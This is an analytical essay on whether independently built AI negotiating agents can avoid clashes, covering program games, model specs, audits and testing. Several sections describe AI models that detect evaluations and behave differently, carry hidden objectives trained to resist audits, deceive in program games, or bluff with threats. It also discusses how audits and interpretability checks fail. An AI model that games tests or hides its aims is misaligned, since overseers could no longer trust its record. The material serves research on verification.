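If an agent's strategy is a readable program, the whole strategy is explicit. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. According to Hadfield and Koh, his main result is that cooperation can be an equilibrium in such games, even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

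A very short program is enough: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect." If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing. This works only if both developers use exactly the same text. If one adds a comment to the code, both programs defect.

Readable code doesn't prevent every clash, however. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) give the example of two AI assistants choosing a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both get nothing. Each side thinks the other will probably submit a program that gives way to an opponent that won't change its choice,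 so each submits "always choose my favourite slot". The programs can read each other's code in full, but neither has an instruction to change its choice, so the meeting doesn't happen.

As a remedy, DiGiovanni and colleagues study adding a renegotiation step. Each program predicts the result if both sides followed their original instructions. If that result would be wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, they switch to it. Here they could replace any mismatch with slot 3, so that each side gets 1 instead of nothing. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the players' strategies that leaves nobody worse off whatever the original strategies were. Surrogate goals are another example.

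The approach weakens step 1 of the argument, because the original rules can stay incompatible. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player will want its program to accept renegotiation at least down to a floor, the lowest payoff that player would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, the floor is 1 for each player. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, it is 2 for Agent 1 and 1 for Agent 2, which is also the most that two unexploitable agents with different plans could get. The players don't need to agree beforehand on a particular improvement to reach the floor, but they may not get anything better.

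The proof assumes that players can read each other's code exactly and that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, but a language model can write a program to play in its place.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly 87.6 percent of the time, and 84.2 percent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The model was evidently following the logic, not just recognising famous strategies by name. But it misjudged about one program in eight on a fairly easy question, and predicting how a program will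 treat a partner that reads its code should be harder.

The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. Ten times, each copy could see its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Those told to deceive wrote programs designed to mislead, but didn't do much better than their opponents. After the first round, the programs read the opponent's code much less and relied more on its past moves.

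These experiments used the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, so they don't show how the models would settle a disagreement about fairness. The players were also all copies of one model. Still, if a developer binds its agent to a program of this kind, the network only selects which program to submit. The decision rule for that game is then explicit, and the other developer's agent can read it before play begins.

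This would be harder in a patent negotiation conducted in ordinary language, because the program would have to interpret the other side's messages, probably by calling a language model. Its rule might be "refuse if the threat is a bluff", with a network determining what counts as a bluff.

### Model specifications

A model specification is a document that describes in ordinary language how a model should behave. Developers use it in training, so it can influence the model's weights, whereas a prompt affects only the conversations that include it. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

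OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the order in an earlier version, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. A message from another company's agent would presumably count as untrusted text, so the model could consider an offer in it but wouldn't have to obey a command.

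Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 deals with this situation more directly. In one of its examples, Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent that represents another. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Claude doesn't have to follow the other agent's instructions, and may become suspicious if that agent shows ill intent.

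Both companies' rules help an agent decide whom to obey and how to behave towards the other side. They don't specify how likely a patent threat is to be real, or whether to prefer the largest total or the most equal payoffs. Developers could add clauses on these matters and share them easily. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that OpenAI released one version of its Model Spec under a Creative Commons CC0 licence, which lets anyone reuse the text.

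Training models on the same document doesn't guarantee that they will behave the same way. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two worthwhile values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers scored twelve models' responses from 0 to 6 on how strongly they favoured each value. More than 70,000 requests produced wide disagreement across most of the models.

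The models came from four companies, so some of the disagreement came from differences between the companies' documents. But five of them were OpenAI models trained to follow the same specification, and Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 distinct requests on which those five disagreed strongly. They differed in size and in how OpenAI had trained them to reason, so the wording of the specification can't explain all of their disagreement. Models from two different developers would differ in at least as many ways.

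The researchers then had three models from different companies judge, by majority vote, whether the responses complied with OpenAI's specification. All five OpenAI models passed on 76.1 percent of a random sample of requests, and all five failed on 1.1 percent. On requests where the five disagreed strongly, they all passed only 17.9 percent of the time and all failed 5.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to principles in the specification that contradicted each other.

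The cases in which very different responses all passed may matter more for negotiating agents. They show that two agents can comply with the same document and still act incompatibly, like the agents that went to different concerts when trying to split the benefits fairly.

The requests were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. But principles regularly conflict in negotiations, as when loyalty to a user conflicts with fairness to the other side. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer definitions and more examples would help. If two companies both included the concert game as an example, with an agreed answer, their models would probably behave the same way in games that closely resembled it.

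The three judges agreed with each other only about 70 percent of the time, often because they interpreted the same principle differently. If two companies adopted the same document and their agents then clashed, each company might find a judge that cleared its own agent and blamed the other's.

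## Checking whether another developer's agent is as agreed

Two companies could agree only on their agents' results, and not on what goes on inside the agents. For example, they could agree that their agents will settle patent disputes out of court in at least 999 cases out of 1,000. Each company would then want to check the other's agent, and could test its behaviour, examine its network, or ask for proof of how the other company trained it.

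Step 3 of the argument, that developers can't check what is not explicit, looks weakest when they check by testing behaviour. To see whether two agents reach a deal, testers don't need to find a prior in either network, or even decide whether there is one.

### Trial negotiations

Torges suggests tournaments between laboratories, which could take place during training or before deployment. He also describes how laboratories could make their systems compatible without understanding the problem. Two laboratories might release early systems that deal badly with each other, and each might then tinker with its next versions until the failures stop. If the changes in behaviour carry over to the laboratories' most powerful systems, those will be compatible too. This would require several generations of systems and clear feedback about what went wrong.

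In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. A program based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, and Claude scored the models for behaviour such as flattering users or helping with crimes. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters for the other's testers. But Anthropic's testers worked through OpenAI's public interface and couldn't run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. Partly for that reason, they reported broad impressions rather than precise comparisons.

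The exercise shows that rivals can test each other's models and publish what they find. But the companies focused on sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and misuse, not on how their models would bargain with each other. OpenAI (2025) says both companies tested publicly released models, so a test of this kind would reveal a clash only after customers had begun using the agents. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, the companies later nearly agreed to another such arrangement.

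A bargaining tournament would need a different design. Testers would have to pair the agents, give each one its own goals and private information, and score the joint result. They would also have to try each agent in both roles, because testing only one arrangement could miss a problem. In the bargaining Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues' agents clashed badly under one assignment of welfare functions and hardly at all when the functions were swapped.

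### How much a clean record proves

Suppose two agents negotiate 3,000 simulated disputes and never end up in court. If p is the chance that they clash in any one dispute, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a record this clean became very unlikely, with a chance of only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one clash in 1,000 disputes. Two companies with 10,000 disputes a year could therefore still face ten lawsuits. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, they would need 300,000 clean tests.

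The bound applies only to disputes like the ones in the tests. If one negotiation in 10,000 contains a serious threat, a random sample of 3,000 will probably contain none. Testers can stage threats, but they have to guess what real ones will look like. A hostile rival will also look for the kinds of dispute that the agent handles badly.

Repeating the same test adds less information than the number of runs suggests. A set of 101 threat scenarios, like the one Oesterheld and colleagues wrote for surrogate goals, gives 2,020 results if testers run each scenario 20 times. If the scenario alone determines whether the agents succeed, testers learn nothing from the repeats. When no failures are observed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/101, or about 3 percent, instead of 3/2,020, or about 0.15 percent.

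### Agents that recognise tests

An agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can recognize a test. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether it came from a live system or a test suite, and counted how many answers pointed to a test.

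If someone picks one test record and one real record at random, these scores rank the pair correctly between 76 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest percentage, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked, assuming the models answered honestly. The figures don't show whether a model would act on what it noticed. The real records came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's private negotiations.

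Every model they compared also rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. So in a trial negotiation between two companies' agents, how one agent writes might affect whether the other treats the negotiation as a test.

Suppose an agent recognises 90 percent of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. If it completes 3,000 tests without a clash, only the 300 it did not recognise show how it behaves when it thinks a dispute is real. The upper bound on its clash rate in real disputes therefore rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

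A company could also exploit this. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests. Testers could make such cheating harder by building their tests from records of real negotiations, but companies usually keep those records confidential.

### Audits for hidden aims

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give the answers it predicted automated scoring systems would rate highly, even when they were worse for the user. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could talk to the model but couldn't see its weights or training data, and a rival company would normally be in the same position.

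Sheshadri and colleagues ran audits on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour in each audit, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

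| What the auditing agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and summaries of tests by Petri, a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and a helper model that wrote varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a tool that pushed the network's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the results worse because the agent followed false leads. When the researchers pushed the network towards honesty, for example, models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

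The audited model's training mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training in secrecy. The success rate was only 22.2 percent on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training in secrecy.

Tools for looking inside the network helped a little with the easiest models. With the models trained more strongly to keep secrets, the tools did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. So a checker who obtained a rival's weights might not learn much from reading them.

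One planted behaviour resembles that of a negotiating agent that singles out a particular rival. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through conversation. But another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked for Anthropic. With that clue, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions that had been trained less strongly to keep the behaviour secret.

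These success rates may be too optimistic for a company checking a rival. The auditing agent knew there was something to find, while the company would also have to worry about false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that develop by themselves, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the network. An implicit decision rule usually develops by itself. But an honest company would have no reason to train its agent to hide that rule.

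### Asking an agent for its decision rule

A checker could also ask the agent how it makes decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately language models answer such questions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary customers. Each customer compared two options on five features, such as an apartment's ceiling height, and had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. The customer chose the option with the larger weighted total. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

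The researchers worked out the weights each model was using from its later choices, and asked the model in separate conversations to state them. The correlation between the stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlations were close to zero for the models before training, so the trained models weren't just guessing what most people like.

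Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for customers not in those examples. When the models chose for new characters, using preferences that the researchers hadn't planted, the training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.8.

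A negotiating agent might need to be more accurate than that. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by

V₁ + V₂ − w |V₁ − V₂|,

where w is the weight it gives to equality. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, Bach pays 4 and 1, so it scores 5 − 3w. Stravinsky pays 2 each and scores 4. The agent prefers Stravinsky if w is above 1/3. If w is really 0.4 but the agent reports 0.3, the other company will prepare for Bach and the agents will go to different concerts.

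Plunkett and colleagues' method suggests a better check. They worked out the actual weights from 50 choices per customer, and a tester could do the same by having an agent choose between a few dozen pairs of outcomes. If the outcomes are certain, the agent's prior doesn't affect its choices, so the tester can study the decision rule separately. Asking the agent would still help the tester find features they hadn't thought to vary.

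Nobody in the experiment trained the models to give false reports, but a company that wanted to mislead a rival could presumably train its model to give them in the same way. The models may be able to describe their preferences just because they were trained on them, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models find their weights by introspection.

### Proving how a company trained its agent

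Developers who agree on training data or rewards also need to know whether the other side used them. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer regularly saves the network's weights during training and records the data used between saves. A checker later repeats some stretches of the training and sees whether they lead to nearly the same weights. The checker can't demand an exact match, because different chips round numbers differently. Other researchers soon found ways to exploit this tolerance and forge a record with less work than real training would take.

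Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud developed stronger checks in 2023. One requires the developer to commit in advance to the random seed that fixes the order of the data, so that it can't pick a convenient order afterwards. Another uses the fact that a network briefly does better on examples it has just seen to test whether it was learning from the recorded data at that point. These checks caught the forgeries known at the time, but a small amount of extra data is much harder to detect.

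A company may need only a small amount of training outside the agreement to change how its agent behaves. Suppose a training record has 10,000 stretches, and the company used 10 of them to make its agent more stubborn. A checker who repeats 100 stretches chosen at random has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of those 10. A company could also complete the agreed training honestly, prove it, and then train the agent a little more. To rule that out, the checker has to confirm that the deployed weights are the ones at the end of the record.

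Repeating the training also gives the checker access to the company's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to produce such a proof for one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. A language model with 100 billion weights is 10,000 times as large, and its training takes many thousands of steps.

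A company could instead let outsiders observe its training. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Anthropic's plan for "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside the company, observe training and talk to staff. They could notice a stretch of training that the company had left out of its records. But even if two companies fully proved that they had trained their agents as agreed, the agents might still clash, because separate runs of the same training can produce incompatible agents.

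### When the checker is a rival

A company that gives its agent's weights to a rival gives away an expensive product and lets the rival practise against the agent. With a private copy of Target, Threatener's developer could try thousands of demands, find that Target pays 15 but refuses 16, and tell its own agent to demand 15. Ordinary tests reveal the same information more slowly. Both companies might therefore prefer a neutral tester who tries the agents together and reports only whether they clashed too often.

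AI companies already disagree with outside testers about access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough and evaluators need the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

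The companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One proposal under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make compatibility hard to check, because an evaluator who sees only one agent can't tell whether it will clash with the other. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

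A rival's access can also end suddenly. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

Updates are a further problem because a test result applies only to the version tested, with its particular weights, system prompt and tools. A neutral tester can compute a hash of the files that make up that version and later compare it with the hash of the deployed system. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the files changes. A different hash shows that the company has changed something, but not whether the change matters.

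Testing every update could take a lot of work. Suppose five companies each have three agents in use. Whenever one company updates an agent, testers have to pair it with the other companies' 12 agents. At 3,000 disputes per pair, that comes to 36,000 trial negotiations for every update.

### When a company gains by cheating

If Torges is right that agreements on compatible agents are largely self-enforcing, checking matters less than it does in arms control, where a state can gain by secretly keeping its missiles. When two companies only need their agents to share a convention, each wants the other to know which convention its agent uses, so they can test openly to catch honest mistakes. Torges admits that the agreement could still fail if a company balks at the cost when it has to carry out its promise, or if new managers care less about the agreement.

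Checking matters more for a promise to deploy flexible agents in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, which each company can gain by secretly breaking. Agent 1's company gets an average of 3 per round if it keeps the promise and 4 if it secretly deploys an agent that insists on Bach. Suppose that a check exposes this with probability d, and that the company then has to accept Stravinsky and gets 2. Cheating pays on average if

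4(1 − d) + 2d > 3,

which is true when d is below 1/2. Agent 2's company would get 2 by cheating successfully and 1 if a check exposed it, instead of 1.5 for keeping its promise, so its threshold is also 1/2.

A check that exposes a stubborn agent more than half the time would therefore deter both companies. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, the best tool succeeded more than half the time on average, but conversation alone didn't. Stubbornness should be easier to find than most of the behaviours they planted, because a few trial rounds would reveal it unless the agent recognised the trial.

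However, a developer caught cheating may not back down. If Agent 1 keeps insisting on Bach, Agent 2's company gets 1 point by giving way and nothing by resisting, so Agent 1's company could admit what it had done and refuse to retrain the agent. Torges points out that repeated play gives each side a reason to hold out like this. In each round of stalemate, Agent 1 loses the 2 points it could have had at Stravinsky, but in each later round at Bach it gets 2 points more than it would have at Stravinsky. Agent 1 therefore gains from holding out if Agent 2 gives way before half the rounds are over.

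In the concert game, a company gains from an agent that looks flexible in tests and then insists on its favourite. A company that expects to receive threats has the opposite incentive. It wants rivals to believe that its agent never pays, so that they don't commit to threats. But it would rather pay than have a rival carry out a threat. Its ideal agent would refuse every demand in a test and pay when the threat was real. Refusing a simulated threat does the company no harm, so even 3,000 refusals in tests would be weak evidence that the agent would refuse a real one.

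## Whether developers need to agree at all

Developers would find it hard to train agreed priors and decision rules into their agents and to check each other's work. Most of this work would be unnecessary if step 1 of the argument is wrong and separately built agents can avoid damaging conflict without such an agreement.

### Coping with unfamiliar partners

Rohin Shah, commenting on Clifton's post about priors and equilibria, objected to the regress of beliefs and also thought the post described a simple problem in misleading terms. The problem, as he saw it, is that an agent's best action depends heavily on who its partner is, so an agent that misjudges its partner can do very badly. Shah worried that talk of priors and equilibria leads researchers to solutions that rely on perfectly rational agents and won't work with real ones. He also found it strange to suppose that developers would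 settle on a welfare function as a rough compromise and then deploy agents that optimise perfectly.

Shah had some evidence for his view. In 2019, he, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained agents to play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves did well together but much worse with people, while those trained with an imitation of human play did better with people. If negotiation works the same way, a developer should train its agent with many kinds of partner and wouldn't have to agree on anything with other developers.

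But an agent often has to act before it knows what kind of partner it has met. Suppose each developer trains its agent to play a single round of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game with varied partners, half of whom choose each concert. Agent 1's expected payoff is ½ × 4 = 2 from Bach and ½ × 2 = 1 from Stravinsky, so it learns to choose Bach. Agent 2's is ½ × 1 = 0.5 from Bach and ½ × 2 = 1 from Stravinsky, so it learns to choose Stravinsky. The mix of training partners has become each agent's prior about strangers. Each agent has the best policy for the partners it trained with, but when the two meet, they choose different concerts and both get nothing.

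Over many rounds, an agent can watch its partner and adapt. Stastny and colleagues' norm-switching agents did this, although a stubborn partner could exploit them. But an agent facing a serious threat may not get a second round in which to adapt.

Clifton replied that two developers can design both agents, and so could arrange for each agent to know what the other is like, whereas the designers of a kitchen robot can't redesign the people it will work with. Shah answered that developers who could coordinate so completely might as well deploy one agent, and that things should go fairly well even if only one of the agents knows what its partner is like. A Threatener that knew what Target was like would make only the threats that Target would give in to.

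Michael Dennis took a position between the two, expecting that developers would sometimes find it easier to agree on a prior and sometimes easier to build agents that tolerate different priors. The details developers can settle in advance are far fewer than the situations their agents will meet, so two agents may know a lot about each other and still clash.

Knowing a partner also helps only if the agent can use the knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told language models what the other side in a negotiation valued. The models described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but the informed side didn't reliably get better deals. It often made the concessions for which it got less in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. However, the study tested whether models could gain an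 advantage, and an agent that is bad at that could still know enough to avoid a disaster.

A direct test of Shah's view would compare agents trained with a wide variety of partners to agents trained on priors and rules that their developers had agreed on. Researchers would pair agents from separate developers in games with conflicting interests, including rare threats. If the agents with varied training clashed no more often than the others, and didn't avoid clashes just by giving in, developers would have little need to agree.

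### Similar models from different companies

Language models learn from much the same human writing, so an agent's partner may be very similar to the agent itself. Torges lists this kind of similarity as one way agents could be compatible without anyone planning it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found problems with its evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The earlier paper had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, and any two answers to one question will resemble each other more than answers to different questions. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this, and they left open whether the effect is real. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses a better comparison, between models'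 answers and people's answers to the same prompts. In almost every language, answers from different families of models were more alike than answers from different people.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, agents may become more compatible as they improve.

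The closest evidence about priors comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters' errors usually range from about 0.1 to 0.3.

However, a high correlation doesn't mean that two models give the same probabilities. Suppose Target thinks three threats have probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 of being real, and Threatener estimates Target's probabilities as 0.12, 0.30 and 0.48. Each of Threatener's numbers is six times Target's, so the correlation is perfect. But Target pays only if its probability is above 0.1, so Threatener wrongly predicts that Target will pay in all three cases.

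#### Picking the same option

Two people who must each name a number from 1 to 100, and win a prize only if their numbers match, often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. If models from different developers share the same focal points, they can coordinate without an agreement between the developers.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, more than 20 models answered questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models matched each other's answers about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly less well on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Prompting the models to choose the most culturally relevant option closed this gap. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better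 than models from different families, so which answer a model treats as obvious depends partly on who built it.

With longer reasoning, one OpenAI model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so two agents that did this would choose different options whenever their lists began with different ones.

In Hanabi, language models cope with unfamiliar partners much better than small self-play agents do. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that teams made up only of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up only of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok and one or more copies of o4-mini scored between the two. This is preliminary evidence from one pair of models, but it suggests that the mixed teams lost few points to private conventions.

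#### Dividing the gains

Similar models could still disagree about who should get more. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product and a seller who didn't. The two sides reached a deal in 98.9 percent of 9,840 negotiations.

However, the split of the gains differed between developers' models. When copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Agents can't get these same shares from every partner, because a Qwen buyer's 70 percent and an OpenAI seller's 60 percent add up to more than 100 percent. Since nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, one side must usually have accepted less. Qwen's most capable model kept only 27 percent when it sold to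 the other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48 percent as a seller and got 67 percent as a buyer.

So the models were compatible without sharing a standard for an acceptable deal. This compatibility may not last, because a company whose agent keeps 27 percent has a good reason to make it tougher, and could do so easily by changing a few words in the prompt. Prompt instructions about patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain, so two companies can start with similar models and make them bargain very differently.

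The negotiations also took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. When delay reduced the possible gains, the extra rounds wasted between 21 and 34 percent of them. It isn't clear how much of the waste came from mismatched rules, because the average includes negotiations between copies of the same model.

Findings differ on whether mixing models makes deals less likely to succeed. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that most models closed more deals with models from their own series than with others. GPT-4o did so in four of five markets. By contrast, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* found that mixed pairs often reached more efficient deals.

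#### Beliefs about threats

Liang and Xu gave their agents the relevant priors in the prompt, so their study can't show whether the models would have started from the same beliefs. There is less evidence on threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises between Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent backed down on the next turn after only 77 of them (27 percent). Claude's and GPT-5.2's threats succeeded at about the same rate.

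But the models differed greatly in how well their actions matched their threats, and their opponents judged later threats by this record. In one crisis, GPT-5.2 warned Claude of "appropriate measures" if it used nuclear weapons, although Claude had already used them and GPT-5.2 had gone no further than signalling. If some models bluff more than others, no single probability is right for all of them, and an agent would need to know which model it was facing.

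An opponent may refuse a threat because it has correctly recognised a bluff, so the failed threats don't prove that the models had incompatible beliefs. A better experiment would give models from several developers the same hundred threats. Each model would estimate how likely each threat was to be real, decide whether to pay, and predict what the other models would decide. Researchers could then count how often a threatener expected payment from a target that would refuse. If that almost never happened, the models' similarity would have the same effect as a common prior.

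### Leaving it to the agents

Torges thinks it is unsafe, though tempting, for developers to rely on more capable agents to solve the problem themselves. He argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis. Better reasoning would have helped each man get what he wanted, but it wouldn't necessarily have led them to choose the same one of several acceptable outcomes.

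Torges considers the possibility that capable agents would stop arguing over a deal and look together for a reasonable principle. He sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents, and their developers may already have locked them into incompatible rules. He also thinks choosing a principle raises the original problem again. Suppose a utilitarian Agent 1 and an egalitarian Agent 2 try to agree on a welfare function before choosing a concert. Each function leads to the concert its holder prefers, and if they disagree, neither gets anything. Choosing the function is therefore the same game as choosing the concert. The agents would face that game again if they looked for a rule for choosing functions, a regress Torges calls "incompatibility problems all the way down".

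The regress shows that agents could fail to agree, but not that they will. It ends as soon as both agents accept the same procedure at any level, such as tossing a coin. Developers face the same regress, because every set of compatible features favours one developer.

Torges therefore needs a reason to think developers are better placed to end it, and his main one is that they know less about who would gain. He adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a slightly larger share, and that they have a common evolutionary history and an increasingly common culture. He also cites the political scientist Oran Young, who observed in 1989 that negotiators have more reason to explore, and to accept any deal that helps both sides even if a better one exists, when they don't know exactly which deals are possible. If they did know, they would try to hold out for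 the best one.

Developers may not stay ignorant of which rules would favour them. Alibaba can already see from Liang and Xu's results that its best model is a weak seller, and every published comparison gives developers a clearer idea. Agents could also agree on a rule before any particular dispute arises, when they would be similarly ignorant of whom it would favour.

#### Rejecting unfair demands

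Agents may not need exactly the same rule if each can handle a partner with a slightly different rule. In a common proposal, each agent demands what it considers fair and rejects larger demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 and Agent 2 considers an even split fair. If Agent 1 demands 60, Agent 2 accepts five times in six. Agent 1 then gets 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, so it gains nothing by asking for more than 50.

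If Agent 1 honestly believes that 60 is fair, the agents fail to agree one time in six, which is much better than always failing but would be terrible if failure meant war. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the proposal is reliable only if almost every capable agent adopts it or adjusts to agents that do. An agent that expects most others to give in may demand more and refuse to adjust.

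#### Looking before committing

An agent could avoid a clash by learning the other's demand before making its own, but DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* why it might prefer not to. Suppose Agent 1's program can detect whether Agent 2 looked first. If it did, Agent 2 probably intends to adapt, so Agent 1 has a reason to demand more.

For example, Agent 1 may demand 70 out of 100 if Agent 2 looks, which leaves Agent 2 with 30. If Agent 2 commits to demanding 50 without looking, it gets 50 if Agent 1 also demands 50 and nothing if Agent 1 demands 70. Agent 2 expects to do better by not looking if it thinks Agent 1 is more than 60 percent (30/50) likely to demand 50. If it puts that chance at 70 percent, it expects 35 instead of 30 but accepts a 30 percent risk of conflict.

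An agent that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash has the same problem, because its partner can gain by demanding more. The renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed avoid this by renegotiating only if the partner would have made the same demand of a program that didn't renegotiate, so a partner that demands more loses the benefit of renegotiation.

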